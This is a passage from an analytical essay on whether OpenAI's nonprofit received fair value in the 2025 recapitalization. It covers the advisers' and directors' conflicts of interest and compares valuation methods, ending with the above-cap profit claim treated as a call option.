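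He also found that the bias had shrunk in recent years, especially among investment banks. He thought this was probably because a Delaware court criticized Goldman Sachs in the 2011 *Southern Peru* case. In that case, a mining company bought a private business with its own shares. Goldman, advising the independent directors, could not justify the price on its first valuation, so it compared the two companies in ways that made the exchange look even. The nonprofit also swapped a private claim for shares, which gave the same opportunity to change the value of either side.

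### What a Delaware court did about a conflicted bank

Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, hired RBC Capital Markets to advise on its sale. A larger competitor was for sale at the same time, and RBC hoped that advising Rural/Metro would persuade bidders for the competitor to borrow from RBC. RBC also wanted to lend to whoever bought Rural/Metro. Rural/Metro's directors did not know how actively RBC was pursuing that business.

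In March 2011 the private equity firm Warburg Pincus offered $17.25 a share. As the board prepared to vote, RBC's bankers revised their analysis so that the offer compared better with their valuation ranges. The directors received the revised analysis at 9:42 p.m. for a meeting at 11 p.m. They approved the sale that night, and Warburg bought the company without using RBC's financing.

Shareholders sued, and in *In re Rural Metro* (2014) Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held RBC liable for aiding the directors' breaches of duty. He valued the company himself at $21.42 a share, 24 percent above the sale price. RBC had to pay about $76 million, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 2015. The directors and the board's second adviser, Moelis, had settled before trial, which is not a finding of fault. Delaware later hired Moelis to examine OpenAI's recapitalization.

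The judge could calculate a loss because shareholders had sued and forced the bank to hand over its drafts and emails. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders to do this, and the two attorneys general, who could have sued in their place, had agreed not to object.

### Who advised whom at OpenAI

Michael Klein, a former Citigroup banker, advised OpenAI alongside Goldman Sachs, according to Data Center Dynamics. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Microsoft reportedly hire banks to renegotiate partnership terms* (2024) noted that Goldman and Microsoft's adviser, Morgan Stanley, had both taken part in a $4 billion credit line for OpenAI. Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) reported in June that the same two banks were working on OpenAI's planned public share offering.

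| Party | Financial adviser | Known ties to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Goldman Sachs, Michael Klein | Goldman: credit line, share offering |
| Microsoft | Morgan Stanley | Credit line, share offering |
| The nonprofit's board | "Independent financial advisors," not named | Unknown |
| Delaware | Moelis | None announced |
| California | "Advisors," not named | Unknown |

Neither OpenAI's account of the deal nor Delaware's announcement gives any adviser's fee, so it is unclear whether anyone's pay depended on the deal closing. There is clearer evidence that the advisers had reason to hope for later business. On the day the exchange closed, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. A listing would be much easier with ordinary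 shares than with capped profit rights, so Goldman and Morgan Stanley could disagree about Microsoft's percentage and still both want the exchange to close.

OpenAI's choice of these two banks to lead its offering doesn't show that either one biased its advice. PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had picked the same two for its own offering, so the choice needs no special explanation. A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check whether the nonprofit's own advisers had other work from OpenAI, or hoped for some, without knowing who those advisers were.

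### The directors

The people who hired those advisers also had conflicts of interest. When the exchange closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Delaware gave the Foundation one year to have a second director who serves only the Foundation.

Before the exchange, one board was responsible for both the charity and the business under it. It had to get a high price for the nonprofit's claim while keeping the business attractive to investors, who would own less if the nonprofit received more. OpenAI does not mention a separate committee of directors who bargained only for the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious people could consistently keep the two loyalties apart. The states' remedy was annual training on fiduciary duties for directors with both roles, which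 may help them recognize a conflict but doesn't remove it.

OpenAI replies that seven of the eight directors are independent and that the board approved the terms unanimously. But directors who count as independent can still have business ties to the company. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service sells access to AI models, including OpenAI's. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm, part of BlackRock, finances data centers in a partnership with Microsoft. These ties give both men reasons to want OpenAI to grow, which the nonprofit also wanted, and no obvious reason to want the nonprofit's share to be small, but they do make it harder to rely on the vote alone.

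In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors fired Altman, and he returned within days. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that the board's membership had almost entirely changed by May 2025. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told the Inquirer that nonprofit control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing is evidence that the nonprofit once tried, but it also gave later directors a reason to avoid a confrontation over price.

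Altman had less at stake financially than most chief executives would. According to press reports at the time, he received no shares in the deal, so a smaller percentage for the nonprofit did not directly enrich him. But in 2024 the board had discussed giving him equity, and nothing prevented a later grant.

### Insiders' stakes and conditional money

Other insiders had large holdings. In May 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in the Musk trial that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer quoted Brockman's 2017 journal ("Financially, what will take me to $1B?") and asked why he had not given most of the stake to the nonprofit.

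The journal entry was written eight years before the exchange and is poor evidence about the price. The size of the stake is more useful. When the exchange closed, holders other than the Foundation owned 74 percent of the company. If they had given up one more percentage point in proportion to their holdings, each would have lost about 1.35 percent of their shares, or some $400 million on a $30 billion stake. Brockman was not on the board that voted, but managers prepare the forecasts that advisers use, and managers with large stakes have a financial interest in what those forecasts show.

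Investors pressured OpenAI by setting deadlines. Axios reported that a funding round led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, required OpenAI to complete a restructuring by the end of 2025, while investors in the previous round had allowed two years. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reported that half of a $40 billion investment was at risk.

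A deadline is a reason to doubt that the resulting price was fair market value, but it is less clear which side the deadline hurt. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, and *The Batch* concluded that this gave Microsoft significant leverage over the terms. The nonprofit's consent was just as necessary. A board that cared only about the nonprofit's share could have used the deadline to ask for more, since the company and its investors would lose heavily if it refused. The board may have done this, because the nonprofit's prospective share rose during 2025. But the directors were also responsible for the business that needed the money, which made a threat to refuse less believable.

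### Which cures would help

| Cure | Fee on closing | Later business | Other clients | Choice of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Removes it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Second opinion from an uninvolved bank | Removes it if the fee is flat | Reduces it | Removes most | Small effect |
| Publishing the full analysis | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it | Large effect |
| Adviser chosen by the regulator | Removes it | Reduces it | Depends on the bank | Stops the client from choosing a lenient bank |

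Flat fees are the easiest to introduce, but the evidence that they would raise prices is weak. Calomiris and Hitscherich (2005) studied cash offers for companies and found that premiums were no higher when more of the bank's fee was fixed. Banks also charged more when more of the fee was contingent, as one would expect if clients were paying them to bear the risk.

Bebchuk and Kahan preferred that a second bank with no other role in the deal write the opinion. This costs little compared with the value of a large deal, but managers can still choose a bank whose usual methods give low values. The second bank would also rely on the managers' forecasts, so it would repeat any errors in them.

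Publication is the most effective remedy for bias in the choice of inputs. Bebchuk and Kahan wanted courts to give more weight to an opinion if the bank stated a range of fair prices and explained how the result changed with each assumption. In their example, reasonable values run from $50 to $90 a share and the offer is $55. The bank can easily call that offer fair, but if it must publish a range, it has to either show that $55 is near the bottom or defend a range so low that its reputation suffers. OpenAI could object that its forecasts are commercially sensitive, but it could publish the range and explain how the result changes with each assumption without releasing the forecasts.

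The strongest reply to the charge of bias is that Delaware chose Moelis, so OpenAI's managers could not pick an adviser likely to give a favorable answer. But Moelis earns its money advising companies and might want future work from OpenAI or its investors. Jennings also had aims besides price, including safety and nonprofit control. A regulator can reasonably accept a smaller percentage in return for stronger safety commitments, but if she does, her decision not to object is weaker evidence that the percentage was right.

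### Honest error about tail outcomes

Even an adviser with no conflicts of interest could have badly misjudged the value of the nonprofit's claim. Suppose the claim would pay $5 trillion in today's money if OpenAI built transformative AI and kept most of the profits, and nothing otherwise. An adviser who puts the chance of that payout at 1 percent would value the claim at $50 billion, or 10 percent of a $500 billion company. An adviser who puts it at 3 percent would value the claim at $150 billion, or 30 percent. Both could be sincere, so the nonprofit could remove every conflict and still not know which estimate to believe.

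Valuation errors suggest bias when they lean toward the answer the client wants instead of falling on both sides of the true value, as honest errors should. Detecting this pattern requires many valuations or an independent benchmark. Shaffer had many valuations, and finance theory provided a benchmark by giving some guidance on discount rates. Finance theory gives no guidance on the probability of transformative AI, and the nonprofit's exchange happened only once.

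Outsiders could check whether an adviser valued the nonprofit's old claim and its new warrant consistently, if they had the documents. Both pay when the company succeeds enormously, so an adviser who treated the chance of such success as negligible for the claim should not have counted on it for the warrant. Not For Private Gain suggested a similar comparison, judging the new package by the financial projections that OpenAI had shown investors. Companies tend to show investors optimistic projections, and an adviser could fairly mark them down. But if OpenAI was raising money on a forecast in which profits passed the caps, its nonprofit's advisers would have needed a good reason to ignore that forecast.

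## Standard valuation methods when a few outcomes carry most of the worth

Most business valuations use one of four methods: discounting forecast cash flows, comparing the company with similar ones, taking the price from its latest funding round, or averaging over scenarios. In October 2025, an adviser to OpenAI's nonprofit could have used any of them to reach a defensible value for the whole company. But the nonprofit needed the value of the profits left after investors had reached their caps, and two valuers who agree on the company's value can disagree several-fold about the value of those profits.

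### Discounted cash flow

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, teaches that a risky asset is worth the cash it can be expected to produce over its life, discounted at a rate that reflects the risk. Nobody can forecast a company year by year forever, so valuers usually stop after five or ten years and add a terminal value, a single figure for everything later. The formula is

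*V* = *C*₁/(1 + *r*) + *C*₂/(1 + *r*)² + … + *C*ₙ/(1 + *r*)ⁿ + *T*/(1 + *r*)ⁿ, with *T* = *C*ₙ(1 + *g*)/(*r* − *g*).

Here *C*ₜ is the cash flow in year *t*, *r* is the discount rate, *n* is the last year of the forecast, and *g* is the yearly growth rate after that.

The first ten years might supply half of a water utility's value. OpenAI, by contrast, had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts that leaked the following summer. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that revenue was $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. The company spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and would have to cut that to 75 cents to earn an operating margin of 25 percent. It had also pledged about $600 billion for infrastructure by 2030 and held roughly $25 billion in cash.

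The table values a company with these accounts using an invented forecast and a 12 percent discount rate. The losses are fairly mild for a business with such commitments.

| Period | Cash flow in each year, $ billion | Value today, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | −25, −40, −45, −30, −10 | −111 |
| 2031–2035 | 15, 40, 65, 90, 120 | 123 |
| After 2035 | Growing 4% a year | 502 |
| Total | | 514 |

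The total is close to the $500 billion at which OpenAI recapitalized, but 98 percent of it comes from the years after 2035, because the cash flows in the ten years that the valuer forecast in detail nearly cancel out. The total therefore depends on assumptions that the valuer cannot check against the 2025 accounts. If cash flow grows by 3 percent a year after 2035 instead of 4, the company is worth $454 billion, and at 5 percent it is worth $592 billion. If the company produces $60 billion in 2035 instead of $120 billion, the value falls to $244 billion.

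Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gave outsiders enough information to value a company of this kind in public. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, found that revenue in the first half of the year was about fourteen times as high as a year earlier, and that computing costs had fallen from more than 250 percent of quarterly revenue to 48 percent. He valued the company at $1.48 trillion, according to 金融界's Chinese-language report *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). He assumed that revenue would reach nearly $1 trillion in 2036, that each $3 of new revenue would require $1 of investment, and that the operating margin would be 27.5 percent. He used a discount rate of 9.74 percent.

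Damodaran's best case for 2036 was revenue of $1.5 trillion and his worst was $200 billion. At the same margin, operating profit that year would be between $55 billion and $412 billion. That range doesn't extend to transformative AI. Anthropic had been pitching a much larger market, which Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) pointed out would equal about a quarter of the world's yearly output. A company with a tenth of that market would have revenue of $3 trillion, twice Damodaran's best case. In a June interview about SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, Damodaran had said he could accept an AI market of $5 trillion or $6 trillion, but not the $26 trillion in SpaceX's prospectus (*Aswath Damodaran on Valuing SpaceX and AI*, excessreturnspod).

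His skepticism is reasonable for an investor deciding whether to buy ordinary shares. He told the interviewer that he values companies "for an audience of one," himself, and would not argue with someone who reached a higher figure. But a charity exchanging property must be able to defend its price to other people. Leaving out the very best outcomes can also remove most of the value of a claim that pays nothing until profits are enormous.

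Other analysts who assessed Anthropic that year reached very different conclusions. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reports that the research firm New Constructs thought the company might be worth $144 billion, about a tenth of Damodaran's figure. The firm calculated that Anthropic's profits would have to reach twice Nvidia's by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion valuation. In *Anthropic*, a June report for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) rated Anthropic's quality at 8.2 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for OpenAI, but thought the prospectus still had to justify the company's $965 billion private valuation from May.

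In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Phalippou (2026), a finance professor at Oxford, refused to do a valuation, joked that his own figure was under $1 billion, and argued that the inputs to these models usually matter far more than the mathematics. He calculated that at 25 times earnings, a value of $1.4 trillion needs about $56 billion of yearly profit, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20 percent margin. The profit needed is higher if it is years away, because investors also want a return while they wait. If the profits are ten years away and investors require 10 percent a year, the company must be worth $3.6 trillion by then, which takes $145 billion of yearly profit at the same multiple.

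### Comparable companies

A valuer can avoid a ten-year forecast by looking at what investors pay for similar businesses. The valuer divides each company's value by its revenue or profit to get a multiple, chooses a multiple from the group, and multiplies it by the target company's revenue or profit. Damodaran calls this pricing a company rather than valuing it, and he expected the bankers selling shares in Anthropic and OpenAI to do it.

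Wang (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* that bankers were considering three listed companies as reference points for valuing Anthropic. The software company Palantir traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare at 41.6 times. Bankers more often use this year's or next year's revenue, but for Anthropic they looked two years ahead, to 2028. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would be worth about 32 times its annualized revenue in May and less than 8 times its forecast revenue for 2028. The valuation therefore still depends heavily on a forecast, which the valuer hoped to avoid by using comparable companies.

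Valuation multiples also differ among the AI companies closest to OpenAI. PitchBook's analyst note *OpenAI: Waiting for $1 Trillion* (2026) compared these companies in July using annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's run rate was $25 billion.

| Company | Value divided by run rate | OpenAI's value at that multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.5 | $513 billion |
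| Databricks | 24.8 | $620 billion |
| OpenAI | 34.1 | $852 billion |
| xAI | 78.1 | $1,953 billion |

A valuer could try to correct for differences between the companies. PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) estimated early that year that a dollar of Anthropic's revenue was worth about $2.20 of OpenAI's, because Anthropic sold more to businesses, on longer contracts. If that ratio still held in July, OpenAI's multiple should be 9.3, which values the company at $233 billion. The highest and lowest figures then differ by a factor of eight, though each is based on a published price for a company.

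Multiples of profit have the same weakness. Computer scientist Oren Etzioni's column *Is Anthropic worth $2 trillion?* (2026) includes a calculator with three inputs: revenue in 2028, profit margin, and the multiple, which is the price investors pay for each dollar of profit. With revenue of $195 billion, a margin of 25 percent and a multiple of 30, it values Anthropic at $1.46 trillion. With the same revenue, a margin of 15 percent and a multiple of 20 give $585 billion. The calculator has no separate input for transformative AI, so anyone who believes in it has to raise the multiple and guess by how much.

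PitchBook's list includes Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. It was valued at $32 billion but had no revenue, so it had no revenue multiple. Its investors were paying entirely for what it might build. Part of the price of OpenAI or Anthropic must be the same kind of payment, but a revenue multiple mixes it with the payment for the existing business. The nonprofit had to value that part separately, and no listed company had issued a claim on it that an adviser could use for comparison.

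### The price of the latest funding round

The simplest method is to apply the price investors last paid to all of the company's shares. If they bought 1 percent of the shares for $5 billion, the implied value of the whole company is $500 billion. OpenAI's $130 billion figure for the Foundation's stake is 26 percent of a value calculated this way.

Even the number of shares can be ambiguous. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. A day later the price had risen to $97, yet Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put the value at only $1.3 trillion. The larger figure was fully diluted, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) noted, meaning it included shares that employees and others had a right to but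 did not yet hold. This probably explains the difference. The two figures imply about 18.1 billion and 13.4 billion shares, so a charity with 26 percent of the smaller count would have only 19 percent of the larger.

A more serious error is to treat all shares as equally valuable. New investors in a start-up usually negotiate protections that the founders, employees and earlier investors lack. For example, suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10 percent of a company, which implies a headline value of $1 billion, and has the right to get the money back before anyone else is paid. Now suppose the company has an even chance of being worth $1.2 billion or $80 million. In the good case the investor's 10 percent is worth $120 million, and in the bad case the investor takes all $80 million. The average is $100 million, so the investor paid a fair price. But the company's average value is only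 $640 million, so the headline overstates it by 56 percent.

In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) measured this error in 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported values above $1 billion. They took the terms of each share class from legal filings, modeled the range of prices at which the company might eventually be sold or listed, and worked out what each class would receive at each price. They then found the company value at which the newest shares were worth what investors had paid for them. Reported values were on average 48 percent above the modeled values, and 14 were more than double.

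The protections were common. Fifteen percent of the companies had guaranteed recent investors a minimum return in a public offering, 24 percent had given them a veto over an offering at a low price, and 30 percent had put them ahead of all other investors. Gornall and Strebulaev report that common shares, which have none of these protections, were overvalued by 56 percent, and that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion after the correction.

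The payments company Square is a good check on the method because the guarantee took effect. In 2014 investors bought shares at a price that implied a value of $6 billion, with a promise of extra shares if a public offering went badly. Square listed the next year at a pre-offering value of $2.66 billion, according to Stanford GSB (2017), and the protected investors got their extra shares. In *Challenges in the Valuation of VC Backed Companies* (2022), Cornerstone Research expected corrections like these to become central to more legal disputes.

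If the Foundation's shares were overvalued by the same 56 percent, its $130 billion stake would be worth $83 billion. That estimate is probably too low. OpenAI had said everyone would hold ordinary stock after the recapitalization, which removes much of the difference between share classes. Investor protections also matter less when most of the value comes from enormous success, since an investor who makes a hundredfold return doesn't need a guarantee.

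The prices investors paid before the exchange pose a larger problem. If investors had expected the profit caps to stay, multiplying the price of one interest by the number of interests would have entirely left out the claim on profits above the caps. But investors in 2025 expected the caps to be removed, so the price they paid included part of that claim's value, and an adviser could not tell from the price how large that part was.

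The next table uses invented figures in billions of dollars. It leaves out the nonprofit's small capped stake and any gain from simplifying the structure. In this example, investors are 90 percent sure that the caps will be removed and that they will end up with 74 percent of the company.

| | If the above-cap claim is large | If it is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' interests while the caps remain | 300 | 363 |
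| Above-cap claim | 200 | 128 |
| Investors' 74% after the exchange | 370 | 363 |
| What investors pay today | 363 | 363 |
| Nonprofit's 26% after the exchange | 130 | 128 |

Investors pay $363 billion in both cases. In the first, the nonprofit gives up a claim worth $200 billion for $130 billion, and in the second it gets what its claim was worth. The price also depends on the bargain investors expect. If they had expected the nonprofit to take 40 percent, they would have paid only $300 billion in the first case. An adviser who uses the funding round's price to decide what the nonprofit should receive is therefore relying on investors' guess about what it will receive.

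The audited accounts are not an independent check on that price. They include a loss of $41.55 billion from changes in the fair value of convertible interests and a warrant liability. Tolomia links this loss to the conversion. When a company owes investors something that converts into shares, a rise in the shares' value counts as a loss to the company. Accountants normally start from recent funding rounds when they value a private company, so the loss largely follows from the rising price.

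Some investors also had reasons to buy besides profit on the shares. Fortune's *When the music stops* (2026) describes how large cloud providers invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and also sold them computing power. OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of OpenAI's total costs. If a supplier invests $10 billion that the company spends on the supplier's services, and the supplier earns 40 cents on each dollar of sales, it makes $4 billion in profit. It could overpay for the shares by up to that amount without losing money. A buyer with no such sales would offer less, and fair market value normally means the price a typical buyer would pay.

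### Probability-weighted scenarios

In scenario analysis, a valuer can consider the rare outcome separately. The valuer estimates the company's value today in each possible future, then takes the average, weighting each value by its probability. The figures below are invented and already discounted for time.

| Outcome | Probability | Value today, $ billion | Contribution, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
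| Failure or a distressed sale | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| Profitable, but with strong competitors | 28% | 250 | 70 |
| One of the largest technology companies | 20% | 600 | 120 |
| Builds transformative AI and keeps much of the profit | 2% | 15,000 | 300 |
| Expected value | | | 500 |

The outcome with a 2 percent chance accounts for 60 percent of the expected value. In the other 98 percent of cases, the company is worth $600 billion or less.

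All of the value of the nonprofit's claim comes from one outcome. Suppose the caps let investors take the first $1 trillion in today's money, and the nonprofit gets everything beyond that. Only the transformative outcome exceeds $1 trillion. The claim pays $14 trillion with a probability of 2 percent, so it is worth $280 billion. The next table halves and doubles that probability and changes the other three probabilities in proportion.

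| Chance of the transformative outcome | Company, $ billion | Above-cap claim, $ billion | Claim as a share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 352 | 140 | 40% |
| 2% | 500 | 280 | 56% |
| 4% | 796 | 560 | 70% |

The claim's value halves or doubles with the probability, while the company's value changes less because part of it comes from the ordinary outcomes. The claim would be worth 26 percent of the company if the probability were about 0.5 percent. An adviser could therefore raise the claim's estimated share from 26 to 56 percent by changing the probability from 0.5 to 2 percent. This calculation can't show whether 26 percent was fair, because the real caps may have been much higher or lower than $1 trillion in total.

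It is easy to misvalue the claim when working from a single forecast. The claim is worth the average of max(*V* − *K*, 0) over all the outcomes, where *V* is the company's value and *K* is the amount investors may take. In these scenarios, that average is $280 billion. A valuer who averages the company's value first gets max(500 − 1,000, 0), and so wrongly concludes that the claim is worth zero.

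The probabilities used so far have been assumed. Phalippou accepts that Anthropic could reach or exceed the profits needed to justify its price, but asks what evidence would let anyone attach "meaningful probabilities" to such outcomes. He points to the small gaps between the leading models in public rankings and to the possibility that chip makers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers will capture the gains. Both are reasons to lower the estimated chance that the company keeps the profits, which is separate from its chance of building the technology. If a company has a 20 percent chance of being first to transformative AI and, if it is first, a 10 percent chance of keeping much of the profit, the combined chance is 2 percent. Splitting the estimate this way makes it easier to criticize, but someone still has to estimate both numbers.

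An investor who doesn't want to estimate these probabilities can buy something else. The nonprofit, however, had to either exchange its claim or keep it. An adviser who left the transformative outcome out of the table would in effect have given that outcome a probability of zero.

### Why past ventures are a poor guide

A valuer could estimate a probability from history by collecting a few hundred technology start-ups, seeing how many became enormous, and using the average result. This method works well for many kinds of risk. An insurer with records of 10,000 house fires can predict the average cost of the next thousand quite accurately, because no single fire can cost enough to change the average much.

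Start-up returns have a heavy tail, meaning extreme results are rare but large enough to dominate the total. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a result above *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α. Here *m* is the smallest possible result, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the average is α*m*/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and the sample average drifts upward without settling as more data are added.

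If *m* is $1 million and α is 1.1, the true average is $11 million, and the top 1 percent of ventures supply 66 percent of it. A valuer who studies 100 ventures has a 37 percent chance of finding none from the top 1 percent. The sample average is then around $3.8 million, about a third of the true figure, and the valuer can't tell from the data that anything is missing. If the sample happens to include one giant success, its average may be several times too high. Estimating α first doesn't help much, because a few hundred ventures aren't enough to reliably distinguish an α of 1.2, which gives a true average of $6 million, from an α of 1.05, which gives $21 million.

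The size of the world economy limits how much any company can be worth, so the true average value of an AI company is finite. But that limit is so far above the value of any existing company that it is little help in practice.

The nonprofit's claim is even harder to value because the outcome that matters has never occurred. Suppose a valuer finds 300 earlier companies that seem comparable, and none of them built anything like transformative AI. That record is consistent with a true chance of either zero or 1 percent, since even at 1 percent, 300 companies in a row would fail about 5 percent of the time. With a payout of $14 trillion, the above-cap claim could be worth anything from nothing to $140 billion based on this record.

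The 300 companies may also be the wrong comparison group. The investment newsletter A Letter a Day asked whether the history of public companies applied to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, or whether AI was a break with the past. If it is a break, most of the 300 never had a chance of building the technology, and their record is no evidence about a company that does. But people have also said this about many technologies whose investors lost money. The answer here depends mostly on which companies are chosen for comparison, and that is a judgment made before any counting starts.

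### Whether investors have already weighed the tail

A defender of the $500 billion figure can reply that investors already know all this. They understand heavy tails better than most people, since venture funds depend on a few huge successes. They also saw forecasts that the public did not, and risked billions of their own money. If a 2 percent chance of $15 trillion was realistic, they had good reason to include it in the price, and a charity's adviser has no obvious advantage in second-guessing them.

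Events in 2026 support part of this defense. In September, investors offered $1.2 trillion when OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). The later cut to $1.25 trillion came after interest fell short of expectations, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). The $300 billion gap in September shows that investors were forming their own view of the company. The $32 billion price of Safe Superintelligence is evidence that they will also pay for distant outcomes.

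The price of a private company is still a biased average of opinions. People who think it is too high can't easily bet against the shares, so they mostly stay away and the optimists set the price. A listing brings in more opinions but doesn't remove the uncertainty. Anthropic's bankers had planned to sell at $70 to $78 a share and chose $83, and the shares closed 17 percent higher on the first day. Some of that first-day gain was probably deliberate, because bankers like an offering to rise.

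Even a perfect price for ordinary shares would not give the value of the above-cap claim. A share price reflects the average over all outcomes, and very different sets of outcomes can have the same average. With the company still at $500 billion and the transformative payout still at $15 trillion, an investor who puts the chance of that payout at 1 percent thinks the tail is worth $150 billion and the ordinary business $350 billion. Another who puts it at 3 percent thinks the tail is worth $450 billion and the ordinary business $50 billion. Both will pay the same price for a share, but the first would value the nonprofit's claim at $140 billion, or 28 percent of the company, and the second at $420 billion, or 84 percent.

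The price does set an upper limit on the probability of a very large outcome. If the whole company is worth $500 billion, the chance of a $15 trillion outcome can't be above 3.3 percent, because that outcome alone would then be worth more than the company. An adviser could use this limit to reject the most extreme estimates on the nonprofit's side. To narrow the range further, the adviser would need a price that depends on the spread of outcomes as well as their average, such as the price of an option.

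## The right to profits above the cap, valued as an option

The nonprofit's above-cap claim would pay nothing until everyone ahead of it had received a fixed total, after which the nonprofit would receive all further profits. A call option pays out in the same way, and traders have been able to price those with the Black-Scholes formula since 1973. Applying it to the nonprofit's claim requires knowing the fixed total. OpenAI kept that number private for years, but evidence from Musk's lawsuit has made most of it public.

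### Who came ahead of the nonprofit

The order of payment that OpenAI set up in 2019 had two steps:

1. Investors and staff would share the profits until each had reached an individual cap.
2. The nonprofit would receive everything left over.

Altman testified to Congress in May 2023 that the nonprofit "retains all residual value," a statement Not For Private Gain quoted in its open letter.

OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected later investors to have lower caps than the first round's 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested four months after the structure began and was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). In 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits now," according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum comment that interprets him as referring to new investments.

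The best record of Microsoft's terms is *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), a January 2026 ruling in the Musk case. The Next Web found the University of Michigan's cap in a trial exhibit. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports testimony about the nonprofit's own cap. The staff figure is less certain because it comes from Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, an anonymous digest that cites a pretrial filing.

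| Holder | Put in | Cap | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 |
| The nonprofit | Intellectual property valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |
| Aestas, a company that held staff's interests | Not a cash investment | $150 billion | – |

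The contracts call these caps "target redemption amounts," which makes them sound like forecasts. Michigan could receive at most $2 billion, but The Next Web wrote that it had already made a hundred-to-one return. When Musk's lawyer asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about the company's $92 billion cap, Nadella replied that the lawyer should also write "zero" or "negative." Early investors such as Michigan would have been paid before Microsoft, according to Particle.news' *Court Filing Shows Michigan's Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider article.

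David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to meet every cap. The figures in the table are consistent with this, since Microsoft, staff and the nonprofit account for $248 billion, which leaves $27 billion for the early investors and anyone else. OpenAI's corporate witness put the total "north of $250 billion." The judge gave that figure when describing 2019, before Microsoft's later investments, so the two totals may not measure quite the same thing.

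Schizer's numbers probably also explain why press reports in 2023 said the nonprofit held 2 percent of the company, since $6.08 billion is 2.2 percent of $275 billion. If so, the 2 percent was a share of the capped payments, not ordinary equity, and could pay at most $6.08 billion unless its cap grew. Ordinary equity of 2 percent in a $500 billion company would be worth $10 billion.

The growth of the caps is the least settled part. The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. The judge confirmed this for Microsoft's $60 billion. Luciano-Adams applies the increase to all $92 billion and adds an adjustment for inflation, and Schizer spoke of increases for "investors" in general. It is unclear whether the caps of staff and early backers grew too. After 15 years, the total would reach $1.14 trillion if only the $60 billion grew, or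 $4.2 trillion if every cap did.

No court decided what any of this was worth. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late. The verdict halted the remedies phase of the trial. OpenAI had hired Ilya Strebulaev, co-author of the study of overvalued unicorns, to analyze the economics of the recapitalization. Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that worked for OpenAI on the case, says he had already submitted written testimony for the remedies phase.

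Still, investors valued the company at $500 billion in October 2025, which is more than the reported $275 billion total of the caps. If someone had bought OpenAI at that price in cash then, and the caps had stood at $275 billion, the nonprofit would have received $225 billion for its above-cap claim, even though no one had built transformative AI. That is more than the $130 billion of shares it accepted, though the shares came with a warrant. The caps actually totaled somewhat more by then, because Microsoft's cap had started to grow and neither figure clearly includes people who invested in 2024 and 2025.

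### The claim as a call option

A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a set date. Suppose an investor has the right to buy a share for $100 a year from now. If the share then trades at $130, the right is worth $30. If it trades at $90, the investor lets the right lapse and gets nothing. The option pays max(*V* − *K*, 0), where *V* is the asset's price on the day and *K* is the strike price.

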